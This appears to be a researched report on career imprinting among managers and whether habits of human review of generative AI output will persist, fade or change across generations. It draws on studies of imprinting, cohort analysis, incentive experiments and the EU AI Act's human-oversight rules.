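# Career imprinting of managers and whether habits of human review survive a change of generation

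## What career imprinting means and what a review habit consists of

Career imprinting is the process by which the employers, mentors and conditions that people meet early in working life have a lasting effect on how they work. Researchers in management and sociology use the idea to explain why people who trained in the same firm can resemble one another long after leaving it. The idea is also relevant to how people review the output of generative AI (software that produces text, code, images or analysis on request), which has become an ordinary office tool since about 2023. Managers often have to decide how much of that output a person examines before anyone relies on it. Most of today's managers learned their trade before such tools were common, but their successors will have learned it afterward. Whether the habit of checking survives this change of generation depends partly on whether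 it is an imprint.

The term "imprinting" comes from biology. In the 1930s the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz described how newly hatched goslings follow the first moving thing they meet, including Lorenz himself, and keep following it. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in a 1965 essay that organisations similarly tend to keep features of the era in which they were founded. In 2013 Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the research that followed and defined imprinting as a process in which a person or organisation goes through a short sensitive period of unusual openness to influence, takes on features of the surroundings during that period, and keeps those features even when the surroundings change a good deal.

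All three parts have to hold. A trainee who copies a careful supervisor but drops the practice on changing jobs has only conformed for a while. If a careful person picks a careful employer, their carefulness isn't an imprint either, because it came before the job. Researchers call this selection, and it can look just like an imprint to an observer.

Monica Higgins of Harvard Business School developed an account of career imprinting by studying alumni of the medical-products company Baxter. In Bridgespan's interview *Career Imprinting* (2016), she breaks the imprint down into capabilities (skills), connections (networks), confidence in particular ways of learning, and cognition (assumptions about the best way to get work done). Checking AI output would draw on at least two of these. The assumption that work needs a second look belongs to cognition, while the ability to see what is wrong with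 it is a capability, and there is no reason to expect the two to last equally well.

Tilcsik argues in *How does your early career imprint shape your future success?* that the same imprint may help in one setting and harm in another, depending on "imprint-environment fit", the match between early experience and present demands. For example, a habit of reading every line may suit a team that writes ten reports a month but become impractical where software writes ten an hour.

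### Why first jobs and first promotions matter

New recruits do not know what counts as good work, whom to ask, or how much care is enough. Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, pooled 183 samples of people starting new jobs. Much of that research is based on the theory that people find uncertainty uncomfortable and so seek information. The nearest source is whoever already does the job. Newcomers also want to fit in, and Cable, Gino and Staats (2013), drawing on earlier research, describe them as especially impressionable in their first few weeks.

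Copying makes sense under these conditions, because a recruit who cannot yet judge a review practice on its merits can at least see whether respected colleagues follow it. If they skip the check, the recruit has the same reason to skip it. But this research is more about the start of the imprinting period than about what comes after. The outcomes in the review by Bauer and colleagues include role clarity, social acceptance, job satisfaction and intentions to leave, none of which measures whether a practice learned in the first month is still followed twenty years later.

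Sensitive periods can recur. Tilcsik associates them with transitions generally, including a move into a very different kind of job. During a transition, a person's routines temporarily "unfreeze" and the person learns quickly, then settles into new routines and learns more slowly. *The evolution of sensitive periods beyond early ontogeny*, a synthesis of mathematical models and animal studies, describes how such periods can appear later in an organism's development if either uncertainty about how well the organism fits its environment rises again or later cues reduce that uncertainty more than earlier ones did. A first management post plausibly meets both conditions, though applying this research to office workers is an analogy.

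Linda Hill, also of Harvard Business School, followed 19 new managers through their first year. Hill (2007) argues in *Becoming the Boss* that first management positions shape executives "irrevocably". The managers had to unlearn habits that had made them star performers. One of them, given the pseudonym Peter Isenberg, took charge of a desk of senior traders at an investment bank and began by advising them to close particular positions. The traders demanded reasons, grew terse and came to see Isenberg as a "control freak". When Isenberg asked questions and listened, they challenged the new boss's decisions far less. An episode like that teaches a manager how closely to examine other people's work and what problems doing so can cause.

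It is harder to establish from Hill's material whether the lesson lasts, because the claim about later decades relies on what executives remember. Wiersma, Lippényi and Abendroth (2025), in *Change Agents with a Past*, provide firmer evidence that a first senior post can matter. They linked Dutch wage records to the careers of company directors between 2006 and 2019. Women executives who, in their first executive role, had worked with other women on the board and with a woman chief executive were more likely to improve women employees' wage growth and chances of a permanent contract. The study is not about checking AI output, but it does trace later conduct to a transition that came well after the first job.

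In this report, a pre-AI manager is one whose first working years came before generative AI was in common use, roughly before 2023. An AI-native manager spent those years with generative AI as an ordinary tool. The division between generations is not neat, because a manager can go through more than one sensitive period. Someone who started work in 2015 and took a first management post in 2026 is a pre-AI manager by this definition, but went through one sensitive period without AI and another with it.

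### Imprints, cohort effects and path dependence

A cohort effect is any similarity among people who started at the same time, and an imprint is one possible cause. Suppose the recruits of 2024 check less than the recruits of 2014 did. Their first supervisors may have taught them to, which would be an imprint if the practice persisted. Or employers may have begun hiring a different sort of person, in which case the cohorts would differ without any imprinting. Imprints can also create differences within a cohort, since two people who start in the same month at different firms may learn opposite lessons. In Bridgespan's interview, Higgins likewise treats an imprint as specific to a time and a place.

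Path dependence differs from imprinting in that early steps make it harder to change direction later, whatever people believe. A company might build a human sign-off into its software in 2015, then add so many other systems on top that removing it becomes too expensive. The sign-off would survive without a sensitive period and even if nobody believed in it. Researchers can tell the two apart by following managers who change employers. If a manager keeps checking at a new employer that has no such software, the practice has moved with the person, as an imprint would.

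### Why age, period and cohort are hard to tell apart

Anyone who compares older and younger managers runs into an old difficulty in social statistics. For careers it comes down to one line:

*year the career began + years of experience = current year*

Any two of a person's starting year, experience and survey date determine the third, so researchers cannot compare people who started in different years but have the same experience on the same survey date. Statisticians call the effects of experience age effects, those of the calendar year, with its rules and tools, period effects, and those of the starting year cohort effects.

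*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) sets out the consequence in algebra. Let α be the change in some outcome with each year of experience, π the change with each calendar year, and γ the change with each later starting year. An analyst can add any number to α, subtract it from π and add it to γ without changing any prediction. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the data which of the resulting sets of slopes is correct.

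An invented case shows how much this hides. In one world, people check one percentage point more of their AI output with every year of experience, and nothing else matters (α = 1, π = 0, γ = 0). In a second world, experience has no effect. Everybody checks one point more each calendar year as rules tighten, but in any given year each cohort of starters checks one point less than the cohort before it (α = 0, π = 1, γ = −1). Every person in every year has the same score in both worlds. The scores would differ only if something changed. For example, if the rules stopped tightening, recruits would keep checking more each year in the first world but would stay at the same level in the second.

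Common research designs do not separate the effects of experience (α), cohort (γ) and period (π). A one-off survey compares people at a single date, when those with more experience also belong to earlier cohorts, so the apparent effect of experience is α − γ. Following one cohort for years yields α + π, because its members gain experience while the rules and tools around them change.

Schröder (2023), in *Work Motivation Is Not Generational but Depends on Age and Period*, shows how easily a difference between young and old can be mistaken for a difference between generations. The data cover 584,217 people in 113 countries, surveyed between 1981 and 2022. The importance people attach to work rises and then falls over a lifetime, and it has also tended to decline over time for everyone. Year of birth explains hardly anything once both patterns are accounted for. Researchers now cite an earlier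 generation as the hard-working predecessors of Generation Y, but described the same people as similarly lazy when that generation was young.

The result assumes that age and period effects follow smooth trends, and Fosse and Winship caution that a single estimate for each effect, whatever the method, is one point on a line of possible solutions. The result also concerns birth years and stated attitudes, whereas the question about managers concerns when they started their careers and how they act. One of Schröder's conditions, that an event which changes everybody is a period effect, still applies directly because generative AI reached 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds within the same few years.

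The problem affects only straight-line trends. Fosse and Winship note that analysts can still identify departures from a straight line, such as bends and jumps. The worry about AI-native managers is that checking will drop among people who started in about 2023 or later, which would be roughly that kind of departure. The table gives the starting year for people with different amounts of experience in three imagined surveys.

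| Years of experience | Survey in 2026 | Survey in 2029 | Survey in 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| 4 | 2022 | 2025 | 2028 |
| 7 | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |

If inexperience keeps people from checking, the low scores will stay in the top row in all three surveys. If starting work with AI is the cause, the low scores will spread to the rows below, reaching people with four years of experience by 2029 and seven by 2032. A change in rules or tools that affected everyone would shift the scores in a whole column. The comparison has hardly begun in 2026, since someone who started work in January 2023 has not yet completed four years.

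Even if a drop in review did move with the cohort, its cause would still be uncertain. It would help to measure the supposed cause directly, for instance by recording whether a person's first supervisor expected AI output to be checked, instead of using the starting year as a proxy.

### The parts of a review habit

A person has a review habit if they regularly examine work before it is used, without being made to. This differs from an oversight norm, which is a shared expectation in a workplace that a human examines certain work and can stop it. It also differs from formal oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed, and which an organisation has to assign and train them for. According to the paper, catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable,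 the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions work.

An individual manager's review habit consists of looking at the work, recognising an error in it, and acting on that error. Research on visual search supports separating looking from recognising. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of missing a target, which researchers distinguish by tracking eye movements. The eyes may never land near the target, they may rest on it for only a fraction of a second, or the observer may study it and misjudge it. Similarly, a log file might show that a manager opened a document and scrolled to the end, but the manager may have recognised nothing.

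Acting on a review is a separate difficulty because it takes authority, time and some willingness to cause delay. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

A manager stops an error only by looking at the output, recognising the error and acting on it, so the share of errors stopped is the product of the shares for these three steps. Take two invented managers, Marta and Jonas, whose AI tools produce errors that are spread evenly across the output. Marta looks at 50% of outputs, recognises 80% of the errors in them and acts on 90% of those she recognises. Jonas looks at 80% of outputs, recognises 40% of the errors in them and also acts on 90% of those he recognises.

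- Marta stops 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.36, or 36% of all errors.
- Jonas stops 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.288, or about 29%.

Jonas checks far more outputs than Marta but catches fewer errors. If he kept recognizing errors at the same rate, he would have to check every output to catch as many as she does. A study that counted only how often people check would wrongly rank Jonas above Marta.

This calculation assumes that errors are evenly spread. If Marta could pick out the half of the output that contains 80% of the errors, she would stop about 58% of them instead of 36%, without reading any more. Choosing where to look is therefore a separate skill, and software might help with it.

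A second reader may also help, depending on why the first one missed the error. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find a letter T among Ls and showed them the same displays twice. Most misses were due to chance, and people often found on one viewing a target they had missed on the other. If Jonas's misses were also due to chance, a colleague with the same 40% recognition rate, reading independently, would raise their joint rate to 64%. If both lacked the knowledge to see a certain kind of error, as members of a cohort with the same gap in training would, the colleague would not help catch it.

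The three shares also leave out false alarms. A manager who rejected everything would stop every error, but also all the good work. The most demanding standard that Gaube and colleagues describe therefore requires people to trust sound output as well as correct bad output.

### Three views of what happens next

On the persistence view, people form review habits early in their careers, and those habits will disappear from the workplace when these people leave. On the circumstance view, current rules, incentives and tools determine who checks, regardless of their early training. On the new-methods view, AI-native managers will oversee AI differently, but not necessarily less well.

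No known study directly measures whether the habit of reviewing AI output is a career imprint. Research on imprinting has studied other practices, mostly among people who began work before generative AI existed, so applying it to AI review is an inference.

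## The case that early employers form managers for life

On the persistence view, managers who check work today do so largely because of their training years ago. The evidence comes from research on other practices that people took from one employer to the next, often without noticing. The best-known case is Baxter, whose former managers later led many of the early biotechnology companies in the United States.

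In her 2005 book about these managers, *Career Imprints*, Higgins traces their success to an imprint left by Baxter's systems, structure, strategy and culture. Baxter put young managers in charge of whole businesses, often abroad. This experience could shape all four dimensions of an imprint, all of which a start-up needs. The managers learned to run a business (capabilities), met others who were doing the same (connections), got used to working things out without close instruction (confidence) and came to assume that this was how a company should operate (cognition).

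Higgins also looked at Merck, Johnson & Johnson and Abbott. Abbott is the closest match to Baxter, because both sold health-care products and had headquarters near Chicago. If the industry or the region had formed the biotechnology leaders, Abbott should have produced a similar group. Higgins instead describes a separate imprint for each company.

In the interview with Bridgespan, she explains that a company develops an imprint by hiring many people into similar jobs, where they reinforce one another's assumptions. She distinguishes this imprint from the company's culture, which can stay much the same for decades while the imprint changes with the work. A firm's trainees of 2018 and 2025 might therefore share a culture of care but have learned quite different ways of working.

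Selection could explain part of the Baxter story. A company known for giving young people responsibility will attract applicants who want it, and they might have ended up in start-ups wherever they had worked first. The research also starts from people who succeeded. In *Where Do Alliances Come From*, for instance, Higgins analysed 3,200 career histories of managers who took biotechnology firms public between 1979 and 1996. Such histories leave out the Baxter alumni whose companies failed before going public and those who never left Baxter.

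### Practices that move with founders and directors

The Baxter case cannot establish that managers carry norms from one employer to another, because leading a start-up takes skill and contacts as well as beliefs. Research on how employers treat women comes closer. Promoting a woman to partner takes a law firm no special technical skill, and firms in the same town and line of business have differed widely in whether they do it.

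Phillips (2005), in *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, used annual directories of lawyers to trace who founded each law firm in Silicon Valley and where the founders had worked before. The sample has 421 firms that existed between 1963 and 1996. Of these, 134 had a founder from another local firm, which Phillips calls the parent. He tracked when each new firm first had a woman partner, and 18 of the 134 had one by 1996.

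For each parent firm, Phillips calculated the share of its years, up to the founder's departure, in which it had at least one woman partner. A 20-year-old firm that had had a woman partner for 15 years would score 0.75. He did the same for women associates, the junior lawyers who work under the partners. Founders were more likely to promote a woman if their parent firm had had women partners for more of its history. After controlling for this, Phillips found that they were less likely to do so if the parent had had women associates for more of its history. Taken at face value, his main estimates imply that an extra tenth of the parent's history with women partners multiplied the new firm's rate of promoting a first woman by about 2.4, while an extra tenth with women associates roughly halved it.

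Those sizes are uncertain, because the model estimates about thirty coefficients from only 18 promotions. The pattern is more informative. On average, new firms with a local parent were no more likely to promote a woman than firms without one. Differences appeared only when Phillips separated them by the parent's record. Some were then much more likely to promote a woman than firms without a parent, and others much less likely.

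The founder's former rank mattered too. Phillips calculated that a parent firm's record on women partners affected former associates nearly three times as strongly as former partners. Associates had usually worked at only one firm and had seen few alternatives. Partners often left because they wanted to do things differently. Craig Johnson, for example, left the market leader Wilson Sonsini to help found the Venture Law Group, partly to escape how it organised work and shared profits. These findings fit the idea that people absorb most when they have little to compare with, but they also show that a senior person can reject what an employer taught.

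Founders need not have intended any of this. Phillips suggests that they copied working routines, such as targets for billable hours or rules on parental leave, which then affected women's chances. He found little evidence that years of working alongside women partners made a difference on their own. About a quarter of the sample had never overlapped with a woman partner but came from firms that had previously had one. The parent firm's record of women partners also had a weaker effect when the new firm's ratio of associates to partners differed more from the parent's. Phillips did not observe the routines directly, so he could only infer their role from these patterns.

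Phillips tried to account for selection, since lawyers who favour promoting women might choose firms that already do so and later set up similar ones. He controlled for the proportion of women partners and associates in the parent firm in the year the founder joined. Founders who had joined firms with more women partners were more likely to promote a woman later, which suggests some sorting. After this adjustment, the parent firm's longer record still predicted promotion. But a firm's make-up when someone joins is only a rough guide to what that person wanted from it.

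The study of Dutch executives by Wiersma and colleagues covers a later career stage, the first seat on a board of directors. The details here come from Wiersma's doctoral thesis, *Imprints at Work* (2025), which contains a manuscript version of the study. The data cover about 1.5 million employees a year from 2010 to 2019. Wiersma followed the same employees in the same jobs as the boards above them changed, which removes fixed differences between workers from the comparison. She recorded whether at least one current director had started on a board with two or more women, and whether at least one had started under a woman chief executive. She counted both male and female directors with this experience.

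Women employees fared better relative to men under boards with more women only where at least one director had started out on a board with several women. In those firms, the estimates imply that going from an all-male board to an all-female one would raise women's hourly pay by about 0.8% relative to men's, and their relative chance of holding a permanent contract by 5.8 percentage points. Where no director had that experience, the same change would lower women's relative pay by about 2.3% and their relative chance of a permanent contract by 0.9 points. Real boards change much less than this, since women held under 10% of seats on average. Early experience under a woman chief executive had a similar but smaller association with both outcomes.

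These results are for whole boards, so they do not show that the director with the early experience caused any change. Companies with a single director allow a more direct test, but their results are mixed. Women directors who had started on boards with several women did more for women's pay, as Wiersma predicted, but women employees were less likely to get a permanent contract under them. An early woman chief executive made no statistically significant difference to either outcome. Wiersma also points out that women who had bad experiences may have left before reaching a board. The women who remain in the data could differ from those who left, in ways that have little to do with their first board.

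*Role models make a difference* (2025), the University of Groningen's summary of the study, states that leaders carry such values from company to company. If a first management post works the same way, it could weaken a pre-AI manager's review habit as easily as strengthen it.

### Habits that stay after they stop being useful

If a practice suits a manager's new employer, the manager may keep it simply because it works, so it is weak evidence of an imprint. Keeping an unhelpful practice is stronger evidence.

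Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008), in *Unpacking Prior Experience*, looked for such practices at two call centres of a large American insurer, which they called InsurCo. Managers there had paid extra to hire from competitors and complained that these recruits did worst. When a customer told one recruit that an appraiser was late, the recruit gave the customer the appraiser's phone number. The manager thought the recruit should have phoned the appraiser and told him off. Similarly, an insurance adjuster who has learned to haggle over every claim may keep doing so at a company that charges high prices for good service.

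The researchers had complete data on 771 applicants, 197 of whom InsurCo hired. They coded more than 7,200 past jobs to measure how long each person had worked in the same occupation elsewhere. They used the data on rejected applicants to adjust for the fact that InsurCo had not hired at random. They then compared experience with two ratings that the company kept separate, an assessment of knowledge and skill (scored from 1 to 5) and the annual performance review (scored from 1 to 6).

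Past experience in the occupation had two opposite effects on performance. Each unit of experience (on a logarithmic scale, so early months count for more) was associated with 0.06 points more skill, and each point of skill with 0.86 points more performance, which multiplies to a gain of about 0.05 points. But among people with equal skill, each unit of experience was associated with 0.06 points less performance. The gain and the loss roughly cancel, which would explain why experienced recruits did no better overall.

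Dokko and colleagues call the negative part "baggage" and attribute it to norms and mental routines from earlier jobs. They checked several other explanations, and neither frequent job changes nor higher expectations of well-paid staff accounted for it. Years in unrelated occupations carried no such penalty, as one would expect if the cause was habits tied to similar work. The penalty was smaller for people whose supervisors rated them as adaptable and for people who felt they fitted InsurCo's culture.

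The most useful result for the persistence view is that the penalty from past experience did not shrink detectably as people settled in. The researchers had expected it to fade along with the advantage in skill, which had practically gone among long-serving employees. This suggests that ideas about what good work looks like can outlast a head start in ability. If review habits behave the same way, a manager might keep reviewing work out of conviction long after losing any advantage in spotting errors.

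This evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers inferred the employees' old habits from performance ratings, without anyone observing them at work. They also counted all past experience in the occupation, whether applicants gained it at 22 or at 45, and the applicants were 37 on average. The results therefore give more support to the claim that people carry habits between employers than to the claim that the earliest habits matter most.

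### Habits, ties and reputation in alumni networks

People who once worked for the same employer may act alike for reasons other than training. They may still talk, recommend one another for jobs and ask one another for advice. A group of former colleagues could all review AI output because each learned to do so, or because one of them keeps reminding the rest. If the group lost touch, the habit would survive in the first case but probably not in the second.

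In *Not All Bridging Ties Are Equal* (2012), Bill McEvily, Jonathan Jaffee and Marco Tortoriello studied lawyers in Nashville between 1933 and 1978. They linked the growth of law firms to ties their lawyers had formed with mentors early in their careers, and argued that these ties had lasting benefits, which they call "network imprinting". A mentor can pass on knowledge that stays with the younger lawyer, but can also go on sending clients, so a firm's growth does not show which of the two mattered. Growth is also a very different outcome from keeping up a practice such as checking a contract before it goes out.

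The first employer may affect what kind of ties a person forms. Dobrev and Merluzzi (2018), in *Stayers versus movers*, report that time spent with the first employer sorts young professionals into those who stay with one organisation and those who change often. Stayers build trust and a reputation inside one firm, while movers connect people and ideas across several. If so, an oversight norm would spread between companies mainly through movers, who may have spent the least time learning it.

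An employer's name can also help alumni who have kept none of its habits or contacts. *Getting off to a good start*, by Higgins and Ranjay Gulati, covers the careers of more than 3,200 executives and directors of biotechnology firms. Firms whose leaders had worked at prominent drug, health-care or biotechnology companies were more likely to attract a prestigious investment bank when they went public. The banks could see the leaders' past employers but couldn't observe their working habits. Some of Baxter's alumni may have reached the top partly because investors trusted Baxter's name.

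Managers who hire former colleagues bring both habits and relationships from their old firm. In the Bridgespan interview, Higgins says that such a group benefits from a common language but can fall into group-think. The danger for review work is that a second reader from the old firm may have the same gaps in training as the first.

To tell habits from ties, researchers need people who have the training but have lost the connection. Audit firms provide some.

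### People whose first job was checking

Auditors examine a company's accounts and the evidence behind them. Junior auditors spend their first years testing transactions and writing up their findings, which a more senior colleague then reviews. Many later leave to work for companies like the ones they audited. Auditing should be more likely than most first jobs to instil a habit of review.

Some former audit partners join a company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its financial reporting. American regulators worried that a former partner of the company's own auditor would go easy on old colleagues. Vic Naiker and Divesh Sharma tested this in *Former Audit Partners on the Audit Committee and Internal Control Deficiencies* (2009). They found that companies with former audit partners on the committee reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls, the procedures that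 prevent and catch errors in the accounts, such as requiring a second signature on a payment. This held whether the partners came from the company's current auditor or from other audit firms.

The partners from other firms matter most here because they had the training but no tie to the people doing the audit. Their results could therefore come from something they had learned, but not from a continuing relationship with the auditor. Of the evidence for the persistence view, this is the most closely related to human review.

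This evidence still has several gaps. A company with good controls may find it easier to recruit a former audit partner, in which case the controls came first. Fewer reported weaknesses might also mean that fewer were found, not that fewer existed. And partners have usually spent decades in auditing, so their conduct reflects a whole career more than a short sensitive period at its start. A better test would compare company managers who left auditing after two or three years with similar managers who had never worked in it, and record how often each group found errors in other people's work.

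### How the argument extends to AI review

Nobody appears to have published a complete argument for the persistence view as it applies to AI review, but one can be built from the research above in five steps.

1. New recruits have no standard of their own for how much checking is enough, so they adopt the one around them.
2. They take that standard to later employers, even where it no longer fits. The studies of law-firm founders and insurance staff support this for other practices.
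3. When they become managers, they build the standard into the routines of their teams, possibly without meaning to.
4. People who start work with AI see less checking in their early years, or a shallower kind, than people who started before it.
5. Review therefore declines as pre-AI managers retire and AI-native managers replace them.

The fourth step has the least support, since none of these studies involves people who started work with AI. The other steps also give some reason to doubt it. Recruits who started work with AI in the mid-2020s mostly have managers who started before it. If recruits copy the standard around them, and those managers check carefully, the recruits should become careful too. The new law firms in Phillips's study resembled their parent firms, and a practice passed on this way does not die out with one generation.

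To reach the fifth step, someone who holds the persistence view has to explain why trainees would not inherit their managers' habits this time. The most plausible reason is a change in junior work. Before AI, a trainee might draft a report, get it back covered in corrections and learn from them what a careful reader looks for. If software writes the draft and the manager corrects it alone, the manager keeps the habit of checking, but the trainee doesn't see the corrections or learn from them. Studies of software developers offer some evidence on whether junior staff do lose this experience.

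The research on baggage also suggests that an old review habit may be the wrong one. Dokko and colleagues note that people are most likely to misapply what they know when a new situation looks like an old one but works differently. A manager who spent years reading junior colleagues' memos may have learned that clumsy writing is a sign of careless thinking, and that a polished memo needs only a quick look. AI systems write fluently whether or not the content is right, so such a manager would still review their work but would check polished text too lightly to catch its errors.

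If all five steps held, the decline would start late and proceed slowly. Suppose that managers have between 10 and 40 years of experience, and that equal numbers of them started work each year. Suppose also that those who started before 2023 check 60% of AI output, while those who started in 2023 or later check 30%. These figures are invented, but the timing follows from the assumptions about careers. Average checking would stay at 60% until 2033, when the first AI-native employees become managers. It would then fall by one percentage point a year, reaching 45% in 2048 and 30% in 2063. A survey of managers in 2030 would therefore show no decline, even though the employees who will later cause it would already be at work. If people became managers after only three years, the first AI-native managers would arrive in 2026.

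## The case that present rules and pressures decide who checks

On the circumstance view, managers check AI output when someone will ask them for reasons, when they have time, and when a mistake would have consequences for them. When those conditions disappear, they stop checking, whatever they learned in their first job. Review could therefore change much faster than it would through retirements. A company that doubled its managers' workload could lose most of its review within weeks, even by people who trained in the 1990s. A new legal duty could restore it almost as quickly.

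On this account, careful managers usually work in surroundings that reward care. Those surroundings may even explain why they were appointed, since a board that wants close control can choose a manager known for it.

### When checking is worth the effort

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put the argument into a formula. A person can either accept an AI system's answer or work out their own. Let P_H be the chance that the person's own answer is right and P_AI the chance that the AI's answer is right. Let γ be the reward for a right answer, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of the effort. Working out the answer then pays only if

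*(P_H − P_AI) × (γ + β) > λ*

In an invented example, an accountant who goes through the receipts classifies 95% of expenses correctly, while an AI tool manages 90%. The effort costs the accountant the equivalent of £2 per item, and a correct classification is worth £20 more than a wrong one. Going through the receipts therefore gains 0.05 × £20 = £1 per item, which is less than it costs. If an inspector starts asking about mistakes and the stake rises to £100, the gain becomes £5 and the work is worth doing. If a month-end deadline then raises the cost of the effort to £8, the work is no longer worth doing, even though the accountant's training has stayed the same throughout.

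Nobody in this example is lazy or naive about AI. Holstein and colleagues point out that even someone who knew both accuracy rates exactly would sometimes accept the less reliable answer. Better AI also weakens the case for doing the work, because it narrows the gap between P_H and P_AI. Reviewing an answer usually takes less effort than producing one, so the formula overstates the effort of an ordinary check, but the manager still has to weigh that effort against the stakes.

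Early training could matter through two of the terms. Someone who learned to do the work by hand may get more answers right (a higher P_H) with less effort (a lower λ). Supporters of the circumstance view can accept this, as long as they deny that many people keep checking on principle when it no longer benefits them. The insurance staff who kept unhelpful habits from earlier employers are harder for them to explain, because those habits seem to have lowered the staff's performance ratings.

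### Lindebaum's model of time pressure and accountability

The formula treats a manager's skill as fixed, but present conditions may change it too. In a 2026 article in the *Academy of Management Review*, Dirk Lindebaum, Natarajan Balasubramanian, Mehreen Ashraf and Patrick Haack propose how such conditions could change "managerial phronesis", the practical wisdom that managers build up through experience, reflection and dealing with people. The University of Bath, where Lindebaum works, describes two paths that this wisdom can take.

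One path begins when a manager with a practical problem and little time asks an AI system instead of looking into it. They stop asking questions, seeking other opinions and learning from the people involved. Because they miss that experience, their judgement weakens, and they come to depend on answers that lack the context a hard decision needs. The researchers call this "epistemic de-skilling".

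The other path begins with accountability. A manager who will have to justify a decision needs reasons, but AI systems often explain their answers poorly, so the manager has to fill the gaps by testing the reasoning and considering alternatives. This can strengthen the manager's judgement, an effect the researchers call "epistemic up-skilling". Lindebaum stresses that it takes persistent effort.

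A manager might ask an AI system whether to move a struggling employee to another team. With ten minutes to decide, the manager may follow the advice without speaking to the employee. If the manager has to explain the move to the employee and to a director, the manager soon sees that the advice was not based on why the employee was struggling, and has to find out.

The model proposes causes and effects, but the researchers did not measure whether any manager's judgement rose or fell. Many managers are both rushed and accountable, and only measurement could show which pressure influences them more.

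If the model is right, even at 50 a pre-AI manager could lose the ability to review after a few years of rushed work, and might not regain it as soon as the pressure lifted. If the loss lasted, it would resemble an imprint, except that it would not depend on a sensitive period early in a career.

### Experiments with money, time and responsibility

Holstein and colleagues tested their argument on 180 people recruited online in the United States. Participants had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw an AI system's answer and confidence level, and chose whether to accept the answer or work out their own. The researchers divided the participants at random into three groups of 60.

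- One group earned 6p for every correct answer.
- A second earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus whenever they chose to work out the answer themselves and got it right.
- A third earned 3p, plus a 6p bonus for working out the answer correctly, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

People accepted 50.5% of the AI's answers without a bonus, 13.0% with the fixed bonus and 19.9% with the selective one. Within five minutes, the same people in the selective-bonus group accepted 10.1% of answers when a bonus was available and 45.2% when it was not. This is good evidence that incentives affect reliance on AI, although people who accepted an answer may still have looked at the image and agreed.

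The bonuses did not always lead to real effort, though. Some participants chose to work out the answer and then submitted the AI's answer, at a rate of 17.3% without a bonus, 45.4% with the fixed bonus and 31.8% with the selective one. Some of them would have reached the same answer honestly, but others admitted taking the extra step to collect the payment. Accuracy was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the fixed bonus and 65.3% with the selective one. The selective bonus helped most on images that people tend to judge better than the AI, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 57.3%.

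Other experiments with financial incentives have had conflicting results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake. In a further study of 853 people, who could not choose whether to receive advice, incentives raised accuracy among those given advice. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offered human raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, and the bonus neither significantly raised accuracy nor reduced over-reliance on AI. The raters may already have been doing what they could. Extra effort helps only if people know how to turn it into better answers, and a short-term bonus does not give them that skill.

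Time pressure has a less dramatic effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates. Half the images had a time limit. The experts relied more on the AI when time was short. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in about 7% of cases. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the errors were larger. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, so present conditions did not explain everything. Earlier studies of time pressure disagree, and in some, people relied less on automation when time was critical.

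The experiment closest to a manager's work concerns responsibility. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. The documents were identical, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted them, some that an "AI employee" had, and some that a human employee had.

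The labels made no significant difference on average, but they did affect managers whose organisations listed AI agents on their organisational charts (23% of managers in the initial survey). When these managers believed an AI employee had written the drafts, their score for catching errors, which also counts false alarms, fell by about 7 points from 44 out of 100. The share of responsibility they assigned to themselves fell by about 9 points from 51%, and the AI system's share rose by about 8 points. Company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern. It fits Lindebaum's claim about accountability, but the researchers changed only the label, so they could not show that feeling less responsible caused the weaker review.

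The managers in this experiment could also ask someone else to review the documents. In the AI-tool group, 98% asked when there was no penalty for doing so, and 45% asked when an unnecessary request carried a penalty.

A manager's circumstances also include colleagues. In a computer simulation described in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), checking collapsed when simulated workers could see others using AI output unchecked, but nearly all of them checked when they could easily see others doing so. A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, but if real offices work like this, a small change in conditions could have a large effect on everyone, regardless of when they started work.

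### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Laws and professional standards can make it riskier for every cohort at once not to check. The European Union's AI Act does so for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It gives separate duties to providers, which supply the systems, and deployers, which use them at work.

In the law's text, published by the European Commission, *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system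 and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

Under *Chapter XII* of the law, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a deployer that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The organisation pays the fine, so the person who reviews the output feels its pressure only if the employer passes it on.

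None of these oversight duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems already in use on those dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also weakened a training duty that already applied. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning.

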